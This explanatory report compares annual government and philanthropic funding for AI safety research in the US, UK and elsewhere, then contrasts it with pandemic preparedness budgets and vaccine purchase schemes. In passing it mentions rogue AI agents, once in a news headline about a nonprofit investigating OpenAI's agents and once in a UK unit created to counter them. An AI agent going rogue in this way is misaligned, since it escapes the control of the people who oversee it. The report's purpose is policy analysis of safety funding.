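The American counterpart is a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Its changing name makes it hard to trace in a budget. Under President Biden it was the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A bill now before Congress would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

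Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The center had received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its budget stayed flat while AI systems became far more capable. The $10 million is less than half the $22.7 million that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI in October 2026, though that grant may cover more than a year.

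The center's money is part of NIST's larger budget for AI. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 25 other organizations asked the House appropriations committee to increase it. ARI (2026) wrote that Congress had given NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for the center. The other $45 million is hard to classify because NIST's AI work includes both a widely used framework for managing AI risks, which belongs in a count of safety spending, and general work on measurement, which often doesn't. A reasonable estimate of NIST's safety spending is therefore between $10 million and $55 million.

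The letter asked for more money in general terms but did not name a figure. Members of Congress have named two.

H.R. 9363, the bill to give the center a permanent basis in law, would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2032. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" for the work the center would have to do and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026 with the $20 million unchanged.

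There was little open opposition to a larger sum. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported an increase, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the $100 million. In July the White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, told the committee that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources". The two proposals would authorize $120 million and $600 million over six years, but authorization only permits spending and does not provide the money.

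Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026. More than five weeks later, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), still put the center's allocation at $10 million a year. That is the right figure to use until an appropriation changes it.

The same story put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, apparently based on the UK's earlier plans. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate £60 million a year is about $80 million. If the new British money brings the institute to £100 million a year, the American center will have about one-thirteenth as much. Obernolte's $100 million would have exceeded Britain's earlier plans but not the £100 million estimate.

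The center is constrained by staffing as well as money. The bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire, and Obernolte offered and withdrew an amendment to remove that limit too. Kratsios told the committee that people who can test advanced models could easily earn more at a company, and suggested recruiting them to work in government temporarily. Ten times the budget would pay for better salaries and more computing power, but the center could not spend it well without permission to hire.

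### What the American money buys now

Two budgets of $10 million can buy very different things. In 2026 the center stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Unpublished results, like those of classified tests, can still protect people if officials act on them. But some of the center's work that anyone could once use is now available only to a limited group, at the same cost to taxpayers.

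The center has also lacked stable leadership. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has run the center as well. Other staff have also left, and in an office this small, a few departures can remove much of the expertise that earlier budgets paid for.

ABC News also reported, citing two anonymous former government officials, that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, in which case a larger budget would be a poor measure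 of how much independent testing the public was getting.

The center may soon have more to do. In September President Trump asked the leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration has not said how it will check that they comply. Government testers could do some of that work, and OpenAI and others are asking policymakers to give the center more money and support.

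### Safety research inside larger programs

Counting only safety institutes misses the safety research that governments fund through general science budgets, while counting everything labelled "AI" greatly overstates safety spending. In Britain, the institute's £240 million was 12 percent of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The rest included more computing power for researchers and up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, which DSIT set up in November 2025 to support British AI companies.

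Spending by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, is harder to classify. UKRI has committed £1.6 billion to AI over the four years from 2026. Its priorities include "explainable" AI, whose decisions people can understand, and "human-in-the-loop" systems, which keep a person involved in decisions. Some of this research could reduce severe harm from advanced AI, but much of it will help hospitals and businesses use ordinary AI products.

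The headline figure of £1.6 billion does not show how much supports safety research. If the share is 1 percent, the UK spends another £4 million a year on safety, which barely changes the national total. At 10 percent, it would be £40 million a year, two thirds of the institute's original annual budget. Estimating the share would require reading the individual grants, as Manifund did for Coefficient, and judging each project by its purpose.

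American research agencies present the same problem. In 2023 the National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million for research on the safety of machine learning systems, with support from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient). This is safety spending outside NIST, but some of it is philanthropic money distributed through a government program, so an accurate count requires crediting each dollar to its original funder.

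Congress is also considering a permanent version of the National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024 and gives academics access to computing power and data. Obernolte, who also sponsored this bill, said the resource would help researchers develop "safe and trustworthy AI". The House science committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none. The resource could make safety research at universities much cheaper, since few can afford to run large models. It would also serve every other kind of AI research, so only the part that safety researchers use counts as safety spending.

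On the same day, the committee approved bills for a voluntary program at NIST to track flaws in AI systems, and for training people to build trustworthy ones. If the bills become law, agencies will have new safety work to do, but funding for it is a separate decision. Without new money, agencies will have to pay for the work from existing budgets, and a list of new programs will make it look as if spending has grown when it hasn't.

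### Other governments

Elsewhere, the available figures are mostly founding budgets or single contracts, which later decisions may have changed. Canada's 2024 budget provided C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, an average of C$10 million a year. Australia announced A$29.9 million for its own institute in late 2025. Singapore gave the role to the existing Digital Trust Centre, which had started in 2022 with S$50 million. The center already did other work, such as research on protecting personal data, so S$50 million is the most its founding grant could have contributed to AI safety.

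India's AI budget is unusually easy to break down. In 2024 the cabinet approved about 103.7 billion rupees for a national AI program, including 204.6 million for a part called "Safe and Trusted AI". At the exchange rate of the time, the program was worth roughly $1.25 billion and its safety part about $2.5 million, or 0.2 percent. Much of the rest was for computing power and start-ups. Counting the full program as safety spending would put India far ahead of the UK.

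The European Union's AI Office both enforces the AI Act and promotes the use of AI, so its total budget overstates what it spends on safety. In 2025 the European Commission offered a contract worth up to €9.08 million for outside experts to help it assess severe risks from general-purpose models, and that amount gives a minimum for safety spending. The count should also include staff who supervise the developers of those models, but not staff who help European companies adopt AI.

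Japan and South Korea placed their AI safety institutes inside larger public bodies. Japan's is part of an agency that promotes information technology, and South Korea's is part of a national electronics research institute. The parent bodies' budgets are far too broad to use as measures of AI safety spending, and even a separate budget line for the institute could leave out staff or computers that the parent provides.

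China's spending is the hardest to compare. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes, is a network of existing universities, think tanks and state-backed laboratories. Its members pay for safety research from their own budgets, which also fund much larger programs to make AI more capable. A small budget for the association would therefore be weak evidence of how much China spends on safety.

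## Comparing the two totals fairly

The 2026 figures in Manifund's table of funders add up to about $1.85 billion, and the British and American safety institutes have combined annual budgets of about $90 million. The real ratio of donor spending to spending by the two governments is lower than the twenty to one these totals imply, because the donor total includes planned spending, money for other causes and some money counted twice, while the government total leaves out safety research in larger government programs.

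### Putting the figures on one basis

Donors mostly report by calendar year, but the British financial year starts in April and the American fiscal year in October. The closest matches for calendar 2026 are Britain's 2026–27 and America's fiscal 2026, which each overlap it by nine months. The AI Security Institute's extra £120 million probably starts in April 2027, so its figure for 2026 is £60 million, not the £100 million a year it may get later. Converting both years at the October 2026 exchange rate from Hürriyet Daily News, about $1.34 to the pound, keeps currency movements from looking like budget changes.

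Multi-year grants are harder to adjust. In 2025 Coefficient Giving promised BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, or about $8.5 million a year, but a count of commitments puts the whole sum in 2025. When giving grows quickly, such a count overstates what recipients can spend that year. Suppose donors promise $100 million, $200 million and $300 million in successive years and pay each grant in three equal yearly installments. In the third year they promise $300 million but pay out only $200 million. Government budgets are usually annual, so they are closer to actual payments. Few donors publish their payments, so most of the donor figures below are commitments and probably overstate what was paid that year.

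BlueDot had also made about $9 million in grants of its own by November 2026. If that money came from Coefficient, adding the two organizations' grants would count it twice. The simplest remedy is to count money only when it leaves the original donor. The same rule applies when donors and governments share a project. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Schmidt Sciences, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Crediting all of it to the British government would overstate public spending, but nobody has published how much each backer gave.

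Gifts of computing power should be counted separately from cash. HM Treasury says that OpenAI and Anthropic will support Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in model credits, while the government is providing £100 million in cash. The laboratory cannot pay salaries with credits, and supplying them may cost the companies much less than their stated value.

Donated shares can also distort the totals. Coefficient invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies and, by default, donates its stake to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. One payment therefore funds a company and gives a malaria charity an asset of uncertain value. If the company does safety work, the cash it receives counts as AI safety spending, but the donated shares do not. According to Manifund, Coefficient expects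 to invest several hundred million dollars this way by the end of 2027, so a total that included both could soon be far too high.

### What remains of the $1.85 billion

Manifund warns that some money appears in more than one row of its table, but thinks this makes little difference to the overall picture. Based on its notes, the possible duplicates come to about $50 million, less than 3 percent of the total. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, is also paying $29.0 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Lightcone about $2 million, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) had made $2.8 million in grants through Manifund by November. BlueDot's expected $11 million makes up the rest.

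Including planned giving and grants to other causes affects the philanthropic total far more. The low case below counts only Coefficient's identifiable AI grants. For several other funders, it uses what they gave in 2025 instead of their targets.

| Funder | Manifund's 2026 figure ($m) | Low case ($m) | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 446 | Counts only AI grants identified by mid-October |
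| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | 0 | No published list of safety grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | 200 | 60 | Target withdrawn, so 2025 level used |
| Macroscopic | 100 | 30 | Ceiling includes other causes, so 2025 level used |
| Astralis Foundation | 100 | 20 | Fundraising target, so earlier pace of grants used |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 64 | 34 | Excludes Moskovitz's share |
| Lightcone Commons | 45 | 40 | Excludes Moskovitz's planned share |
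| AISTOF, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund | 63 | 0 | Treated as money passed on from other donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | 20 | 10 | Winners not announced, so 2025 level used |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (Jan Beckers) | 10 | 0 | Promised in September, with no published payments |
| **Total** | **1,852** | **640** | |

Coefficient's $446 million consists of $240.6 million on its main AI fund's list, $160 million for Resolution, $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute and about $35 million for Redwood Research. The Redwood figure is half of the $70 million that Coefficient has described as covering two years. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* dates a Redwood grant of $36.6 million to November 2025. If that grant was the first part of the $70 million, $33.4 million is left for 2026, which is still close to $35 million.

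The $1 billion figure for Coefficient's allocation to catastrophic risks is doubtful even as a total for all such risks. TNW reported that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, with roughly half going to global health charities recommended by GiveWell. If the other $1 billion went to catastrophic risks, nothing would remain for Coefficient's other causes. So at least one of these round figures must be imprecise, or they may cover different things, such as commitments and payments.

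The $1.85 billion total is almost certainly too high, because it assumes that all of Coefficient's $1 billion goes to AI, that every funder meets its target and that no money is counted twice. The $640 million total is probably too low, because it omits the last weeks of Coefficient's year and everything from the OpenAI Foundation. If Coefficient's AI grants continued at the same average pace until December, they would reach about $565 million. Adding the $130 million in grants that the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalizing, some of which may be for other causes, brings the overall total to about $900 million. That is a reasonable single estimate, although one more grant the size of Resolution's would change it noticeably.

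The range for 2025 is much narrower because the year is over. Manifund's figures for that year total $566 million. A low estimate of about $460 million leaves out Coefficient's catastrophic-risks fund ($85 million) and three funds that may mostly pass on other donors' money ($22 million). A high estimate of about $620 million keeps them and adds money missing from the table: about $27 million that Coefficient says it committed beyond its main AI list, perhaps $20 million from Astralis, and $7 million from the Future of Life Institute.

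### Donors and governments side by side

The low case for governments includes only budgets clearly assigned to AI safety institutes. The high case adds all of the US standards agency's AI research and measurement budget and a tenth of the AI spending planned by UKRI, Britain's main research funder. It also assumes the British institute's extra £120 million covers four years from April 2026. The two research budgets have no separate 2025 figures, so the table uses their later levels for both years.

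| Payer | 2025 low ($m) | 2025 high ($m) | 2026 low ($m) | 2026 high ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | 460 | 620 | 640 | 1,850 |
| UK government | 89 | 142 | 80 | 174 |
| US government | 10 | 55 | 10 | 55 |
| Other governments with usable figures | 7 | 20 | 7 | 40 |
| **All these governments** | **106** | **217** | **97** | **269** |

The row for other governments is the weakest. Its low case is the yearly average for Canada's institute at an approximate exchange rate. Its high case also includes India's safety program and the European Commission's contract for outside experts, as if each government had spent the whole sum in one year. For 2026, it also counts all of Australia's funding for its new institute as if it were spent that year. China, Japan and South Korea are missing because their safety spending is part of much larger budgets.

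Even the high case for the US may be too low. AI Forge, a joint program of the National Science Foundation and the defense research agency DARPA, funds university research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Each award is worth about $1.5 million for one year. The number of awards is not known, but twenty would add $30 million, three times the federal testing center's budget.

### How the definition changes the answer

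A narrow count would include only research on severe risks and exclude grants for training, advocacy and policy work, which make up an unknown but substantial part of donors' spending. If research made up only half of donors' low case for 2025, it would still total $230 million. That is slightly more than the governments' entire high case, which also includes some spending on other work.

A broad count that included all AI security and regulation would raise the government figures much more. Koopman reported that Britain's October 2026 Budget included money for biosecurity, cyber defense and a unit to deal with rogue AI agents. Together with the institute's extra £120 million, this comes to £455 million. If the government spends it evenly over three years on top of the institute's existing budget, the British total will be about £212 million ($284 million) a year. Counting the regulators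 who enforce laws such as the EU's AI Act would raise the public total further, but no complete figure exists.

Donors' total is also larger under the broad definition, which includes much of the OpenAI Foundation's work on biological and cyber defense and some of Coefficient's biosecurity grants. Using the broad definition for governments and the narrow one for donors would make the gap look much smaller than it is.

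### How the answer varies between countries

Coefficient's grants in 2025 were about forty times the total public funding for the US testing center. This ratio compares spending by two American funders, but it doesn't measure how much each contributes to American research, because donors based in the United States pay for work in many countries.

In Britain, by contrast, the government could be the largest payer. It spends about $80 million a year on the institute alone. Donors would match that within Britain if British organizations received about an eighth of the 2026 low case. They may well receive that much, but funders' lists don't include totals by country. Safety is still a small part of Britain's public research spending. DSIT (2025) planned to spend £58.5 billion on research and development over the four years to March 2030, and the institute's original £240 million was 0.4 percent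 of that.

### A funding map and a yearly total

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, published a map of AI safety funding in October 2026 with a much larger total of $2.879 billion, which combines past grants, transfers between organizations and projected giving. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used her earlier count of more than $1 billion to argue that wealthy donors were manufacturing public distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025).

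The map is useful for tracing connections, such as whether two apparently independent groups depend on the same donor. Because it records transfers separately from the original gifts, a reader can follow the money back through the organizations that passed it on.

The $2.879 billion total does not show how much donors spent in a given year, or whether they spent more than governments. It covers many years and includes money that nobody has paid yet, so dividing it by the American center's $10 million budget, which gives a ratio of 288 to one, does not compare annual spending. Donors also may not have spent all of the increase between Weiss-Blatt's two counts in the year that separated them, because some of it could come from projections or from older grants that the first count missed.

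Manifund's Trace database has the same limitation when used to measure yearly spending. It records $3.5 billion across more than 4,900 grants, the earliest from 2007, and some of its figures are estimates. For example, it puts AISTOF's lifetime giving at $47 million but lists individual grants for only 9 percent of that amount. To compare either source with a government budget, a researcher would have to select one year, remove transfers and projections, and check what each grant was for.

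### Company spending and total investment

AI companies may spend more on safety than donors and governments combined, but the evidence is poor. The largest recent gift with a published value came from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which in October 2026 promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. At NVIDIA's own valuation, the gift averages $50 million a year, more than half the British institute's cash budget for 2026. Manifund leaves it out of its table.

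That figure does not include what companies spend on their own safety teams, which they do not normally separate from other research in their accounts. Company spending could easily exceed the philanthropic total. For illustration, five teams of 100 researchers, with each researcher costing $1 million a year including computing power, would cost $500 million a year, about as much as all donors gave in 2025.

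All of these sums are tiny compared with investment in AI as a whole. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker* adds $211 billion of private funding for AI companies in 2025 to $376 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The total, $587 billion, is 700 to 1,040 times what donors and the governments in the table spent on safety that year.

The $587 billion is uncertain. The four companies don't separate AI data centers from others, which inflates the total, and some money may be counted twice because an AI start-up may spend what it raises on computing power from one of them. AIAIAI.FYI also leaves out government programs and other companies' capital spending, which lowers the total. Even if the total were twice the true figure, investors would have spent at least $350 for every dollar that went to safety. At the third-quarter pace, investment in 2026 will reach about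 $1.29 trillion, more than double the previous year's. If donors give $900 million, their spending will have grown more slowly than the industry's.

### Who pays more

Donors pay more than governments for AI safety, probably by a wide margin. In both years, the low estimate for donors is more than twice the high estimate for governments. The count would have to be missing more than $370 million of government spending to close that gap for 2026. China's research budgets or secret American programs could contain that much, but no published figures show that they do.

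Multi-year grants are a more serious weakness in the comparison. If half of the money in the 2026 low case were for later years, donors would be paying about $320 million that year, not far above the governments' $269 million. Payments from earlier grants would widen the gap again. The balance could also change in 2027, when Britain's new funding probably starts and many Anthropic employees become free to donate their shares.

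## How pandemic preparedness is paid for

Governments pay for most pandemic preparedness, while donors pay for most AI safety work done outside companies. One US agency, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, had a budget of $3.69 billion in fiscal 2026, which is 14 to 38 times the estimated AI safety spending of all the governments counted so far.

Like much AI safety work, pandemic preparedness is a public good whose benefits cross borders. But pandemics have happened many times, and governments have decades of experience budgeting for them.

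### What American taxpayers buy

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, pays for vaccines, drugs and tests that have few customers in normal times. Its Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) shares the cost of late-stage development with companies. Project BioShield buys the products that work, and the Strategic National Stockpile stores them.

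The 2025 to 2027 figures below, in millions of dollars, come from ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026). The 2020 column shows the last regular budget that Congress passed before COVID-19 spread.

| Program | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 562 | 1,015 | 1,050 | 760 |
| Project BioShield | 735 | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 705 | 980 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
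| Pandemic influenza | 260 | 308 | 308 | 308 |
| Hospital and health care readiness | 276 | 305 | 307 | 30 |
| **These five programs** | **2,538** | **3,433** | **3,515** | **2,823** |

BARDA and BioShield also prepare for chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks, so the table overstates what the agency spends on pandemics. But the table leaves out the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which tracks outbreaks, and the National Institutes of Health, which fund much of the underlying research.

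ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* shows BARDA losing $396 million, but about $106 million of that is salaries moving to another budget line, which the table adds back. ASPR's total would fall by $356 million. Within that total, a line called "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" would grow to $327 million, almost all of it for a reserve of drug ingredients meant to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. Everything else would fall by about $680 million, or 18 percent. The request would also end a $10 million program for "Disease X", a placeholder name for a pathogen not yet identified.

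Congress often ignores such requests. For 2026 the president asked for $2.83 billion for ASPR, and Congress provided $3.69 billion. Congress had not settled the 2027 budget when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its health bill on November 16, more than six weeks into the fiscal year. The House Appropriations Committee's version would add $105 million for medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and antidotes. But R&D World reported that the House version would cut $237 million from hospital preparedness and leave ASPR with $44 million less overall.

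Annual budget totals also may not reflect sharp changes in what the money buys. In May 2025 the health department cancelled a $590 million award to Moderna for pandemic influenza vaccines, including one against bird flu. In August it began winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines carry genetic instructions for making a piece of a virus, and manufacturers can adapt them to a new virus unusually quickly. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that they protect poorly against respiratory infections, but many vaccine researchers disagreed. BARDA's budget for the year stayed at $1.015 billion.

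### International funds and private donors

International funding is much smaller than experts have recommended. In 2021 an independent panel set up by the G20 group of large economies called for at least $15 billion a year in additional international money for five years, including $10 billion a year through a new global fund. The World Bank opened its Pandemic Fund the following year to help poorer countries improve their laboratories, disease surveillance and health workforces. The fund awarded $338 million in its first round and $547 million in its second. The two rounds total less than a tenth of what the panel wanted such a fund to raise in a single year.

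Later estimates of need cover different things. In 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank put the full cost of preparedness at about $31 billion a year, mostly in low- and middle-income countries, and estimated that about $10.5 billion of it would have to come from new international funding. *From Crisis to Confidence*, published in the Asian Development Bank's *Development Asia*, gives a range of $24.8 billion to $43 billion a year and says the benefits exceed the costs by more than ten to one. It also cites an analysis that found over $1,000 in economic gains for every dollar spent in "COVID-like pandemic scenarios". That ratio apparently applies only if such a pandemic occurs, so it is a poor guide to the return on an ordinary year's budget.

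WHO coordinates the response to outbreaks, but preparedness is only part of its work. Its main budget for 2026 and 2027 is $4.2 billion, or $2.1 billion a year, about a fifth less than its staff first proposed. The United States, historically its largest funder, left in January 2026. The Gates Foundation is one of WHO's largest remaining contributors, although much of its money has gone to eradicating polio.

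Donors have mattered more in creating new institutions. In 2017 the Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British foundation that funds health research, helped launch the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics. Each promised $100 million of CEPI's first $460 million, together more than 40 percent. At a fundraising summit in 2022, they together promised $300 million of just over $1.5 billion, but their share fell to about a fifth because governments increased their contributions faster.

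CEPI also replaced part of the funding lost in one of the American cancellations. In December 2025 it promised up to $54 million, less than a tenth of the cancelled award, for a late-stage trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine. That kept the vaccine moving toward approval but could not pay for everything in the original contract.

Coefficient Giving has funded biosecurity since the mid-2010s. In 2017, for example, it gave $16 million to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies policy on epidemics and biological weapons. Coefficient Giving concentrates on the most catastrophic pandemics, including ones people might cause deliberately. It has not made public how much of its $1 billion allocation for catastrophic risks in 2026 will go to this work, but even the full $1 billion would be far less than ASPR's budget.

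### Spending after an outbreak

Public funding for preparedness tends to rise after an outbreak and fall as memories of it fade. People in the field call this the cycle of panic and neglect. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress built up a program to prepare hospitals for emergencies. The program received $515 million in fiscal 2004, but by 2020, when COVID-19 patients began to fill hospitals, its funding had fallen to $276 million.

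Emergency funding has followed the same pattern. In December 2014 Congress provided $5.4 billion to fight Ebola. When the Zika virus spread in early 2016, President Obama requested $1.9 billion, but Congress took more than seven months to approve $1.1 billion. In the meantime, the administration diverted $589 million from other programs, most of it unspent Ebola money.

The surge during COVID-19 was far larger. One relief law, passed in March 2020, set aside up to $16 billion for the Strategic National Stockpile, about 23 times that year's regular budget for the stockpile. In June 2023, as part of a deal on the national debt, Congress took back about $27 billion in unspent COVID-19 money from across the government. Ordinary budget tables omit most of these changes. For instance, the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* (2026) generally excludes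 emergency funds from its totals.

Regular budgets kept some of the increase. The five programs in the table received 38 percent more in 2026 than in 2020, but consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter over that period, so the real increase was only about 10 percent. The president's 2027 request would leave the five programs with less purchasing power than they had before COVID-19.

Manufacturing capacity shrinks along with funding. Factories close or switch to other products when orders stop, and rebuilding them may take too long once a new outbreak begins. Politicians also have weak incentives to maintain protection when voters never see it work.

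### What spare vaccine capacity would be worth

Vaccine factories are a good test of whether preparation is worth the money, because economists can estimate the costs of both spare capacity and delay. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) compared building capacity before the next pandemic with waiting until it starts. After COVID-19 was detected, it took about two years to produce enough vaccine for 70 percent of the world's population. Most of that time was spent expanding production rather than discovering or approving vaccines.

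The estimate of how often pandemics occur uses work by Marani and colleagues on 476 epidemics since 1600. The full record shows what share of epidemics are severe, and the last 20 years of data show how often epidemics of any size now occur. Seven of those 20 years had a detectable epidemic, a rate of 35 percent. An estimated 2.7 percent of epidemics are at least as deadly as COVID-19, so the chance of one that deadly is roughly 1 percent a year (0.35 × 0.027).

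The study values each pandemic death at $1.3 million, a global estimate of the value of a statistical life, which is what people or governments will spend to prevent one expected death. It adds lost economic output and the future earnings that students lose when schools close. The expected loss from pandemics comes to $712 billion a year, 73 percent of it from deaths. At the study's discount rate of 4 percent, all future losses are equivalent to $17.8 trillion today.

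The proposed program would spend $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year on maintenance. The aim is to be able to vaccinate 70 percent of the world within six months. Between pandemics, drug companies could rent the factories to make ordinary vaccines. The model compares this program with a fairly capable response in which governments also build factories before regulators approve a vaccine, but only once the pandemic has begun. With advance investment, the world would reach the 70 percent target about seven months sooner.

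| Expected value today ($bn) | Build in advance | Wait for a pandemic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of vaccination | 785 | 246 | 539 |
| Costs after rental income | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| **Net benefit** | **735** | **231** | **504** |

These figures cover only the next significant pandemic. They assume a 20 percent chance that no vaccine works and that vaccines can prevent only half of the harm. The net gain falls from $504 billion to $288 billion if vaccines can prevent only 30 percent of the harm, and to $293 billion if pandemics are half as frequent as assumed. Waiting would be the better choice only if pandemics were about 20 times rarer than the study assumes.

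The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact numbers. The estimate of lost output is based on only five past epidemics, and many of the cost figures come originally from news reports and interviews with industry experts. The model also assumes the reserve factories will work when needed. During COVID-19, Emergent BioSolutions, which had a contract to keep capacity in reserve, contaminated vaccines it was making for Johnson & Johnson. Glennerster and colleagues therefore suggest letting companies use the reserve factories to make other vaccines, which would show whether the factories still worked.

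If the United States built capacity for its own population and no other country did, it would still gain $61 billion, or $183 per person. Brazil would gain $15 billion. Other countries would benefit too, because a country with its own factories competes less for scarce supplies in a crisis. That gives each country some reason to free ride by letting others build first, but the gains from acting alone are large enough that the lack of a global agreement is a weak excuse for doing nothing.

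### How an advance purchase works

If a company builds a vaccine factory early, the vaccine may fail, or it may succeed and governments may then insist on a low price. The company has little bargaining power once it has paid for the factory. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40 a dose, while Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that each additional course of annual capacity was worth $5,800 to society in early 2021.

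An advance purchase commitment reduces the risk that a successful product will not pay. It works in four steps:

1. The buyer specifies the product it wants and who will decide whether the product is good enough, usually a drug regulator.
2. The buyer signs a binding contract to purchase a given quantity at a given price if the product passes.
3. The company invests its own money in development and production.
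4. If the product passes, the buyer pays on delivery. If it fails, the buyer owes nothing.

In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for the first 100 million doses of its COVID-19 vaccine, or $19.50 a dose, once regulators had authorized the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered it. Pfizer received authorization that December. A research grant, by contrast, costs the funder money even if the project fails, but it helps smaller companies that cannot afford to wait for payment.

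Donors and governments have also made such commitments for poorer countries. In 2009 Italy, the UK, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. The Gates Foundation provided $50 million, about 3 percent. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent of the annual target, became eligible for 15 percent of the money, or $225 million. It could sell each dose for $3.50 and receive another $3.50 from the fund. The subsidy ran out after about 64 million doses, and the company then had to keep supplying the vaccine for no more than $3.50 a dose until its ten-year contract ended. The first suppliers had already developed suitable vaccines, so the commitment is better evidence that guaranteed sales expand production than that they lead to inventions.

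Project BioShield gives companies a more permanent buyer. Since 2007 BARDA has invested in 39 products through it, and 27 have reached the national stockpile or supplier-managed reserves. ASPR calls these purchases a "market guarantee" because several of the products would otherwise have few or no buyers.

Glennerster and colleagues prefer paying for vaccine factories to paying for doses. A fixed price per dose gives a company little reason to deliver in March instead of September, even if many people die because of the delay. Buying doses in advance may also just move one country ahead of others in the queue, whereas paying for extra capacity gets doses to every country sooner. The UK has taken a similar approach with Moderna's mRNA vaccine plant at Harwell, which the UK government says opened in the year to July 2026. Under a ten-year partnership, the plant can make routine vaccines in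 normal times and switch to a new one in an emergency.

### Where biosecurity and AI safety overlap

Some spending counts toward both AI safety and pandemic preparedness, because AI could help people build biological weapons and could also help scientists detect and treat the diseases those weapons cause. Britain's £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, announced in October 2026, is the largest clear example in the budgets counted here. HM Treasury allocates £100 million to an AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million to surveillance and medical countermeasures.

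The AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent nonprofit. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will begin by using AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. That work would help against a natural outbreak as well as an attack, so most of the initiative is better understood as pandemic preparedness that uses AI than as a check on AI companies. The lab also adds to a much larger program, a billion-pound investment in laboratories and other national facilities described in the UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*.

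OpenAI is giving the lab £100 million in computing power and credits, as well as access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Because the lab will rely on both AI companies for some of its main tools, it could find it hard to judge the dangers of their models impartially.

The government also wants philanthropists to help fund the lab. CEPI's early history suggests that donors and governments can build an institution together, although in that case the two foundations paid much more of the initial cost. Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation already support biological defense, but neither has published a commitment to the lab.

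AI companies also fund some research on the overlap between AI safety and pandemic preparedness. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a study of whether AI helps novices carry out a multi-step laboratory procedure. The study compares a group that can use a leading AI model with one that has only the internet. Independent biosafety and security experts will review the results before publication.

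### How far the comparison goes

Pandemic preparedness shows that governments can spend billions of dollars a year on protection against rare disasters, even when other countries also benefit. It also shows that companies underinvest when they capture only a small part of the value of acting early, and that budgets raised in response to a crisis may shrink once it is over. All three lessons apply to AI safety.

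There is much better evidence for estimating the risk of pandemics than the risk from AI. Glennerster and colleagues used four centuries of epidemics to estimate how often severe ones occur. AI has caused serious incidents, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but no global catastrophe from which to calculate a rate. Estimates of how much to spend on AI safety therefore depend far more on expert judgment.

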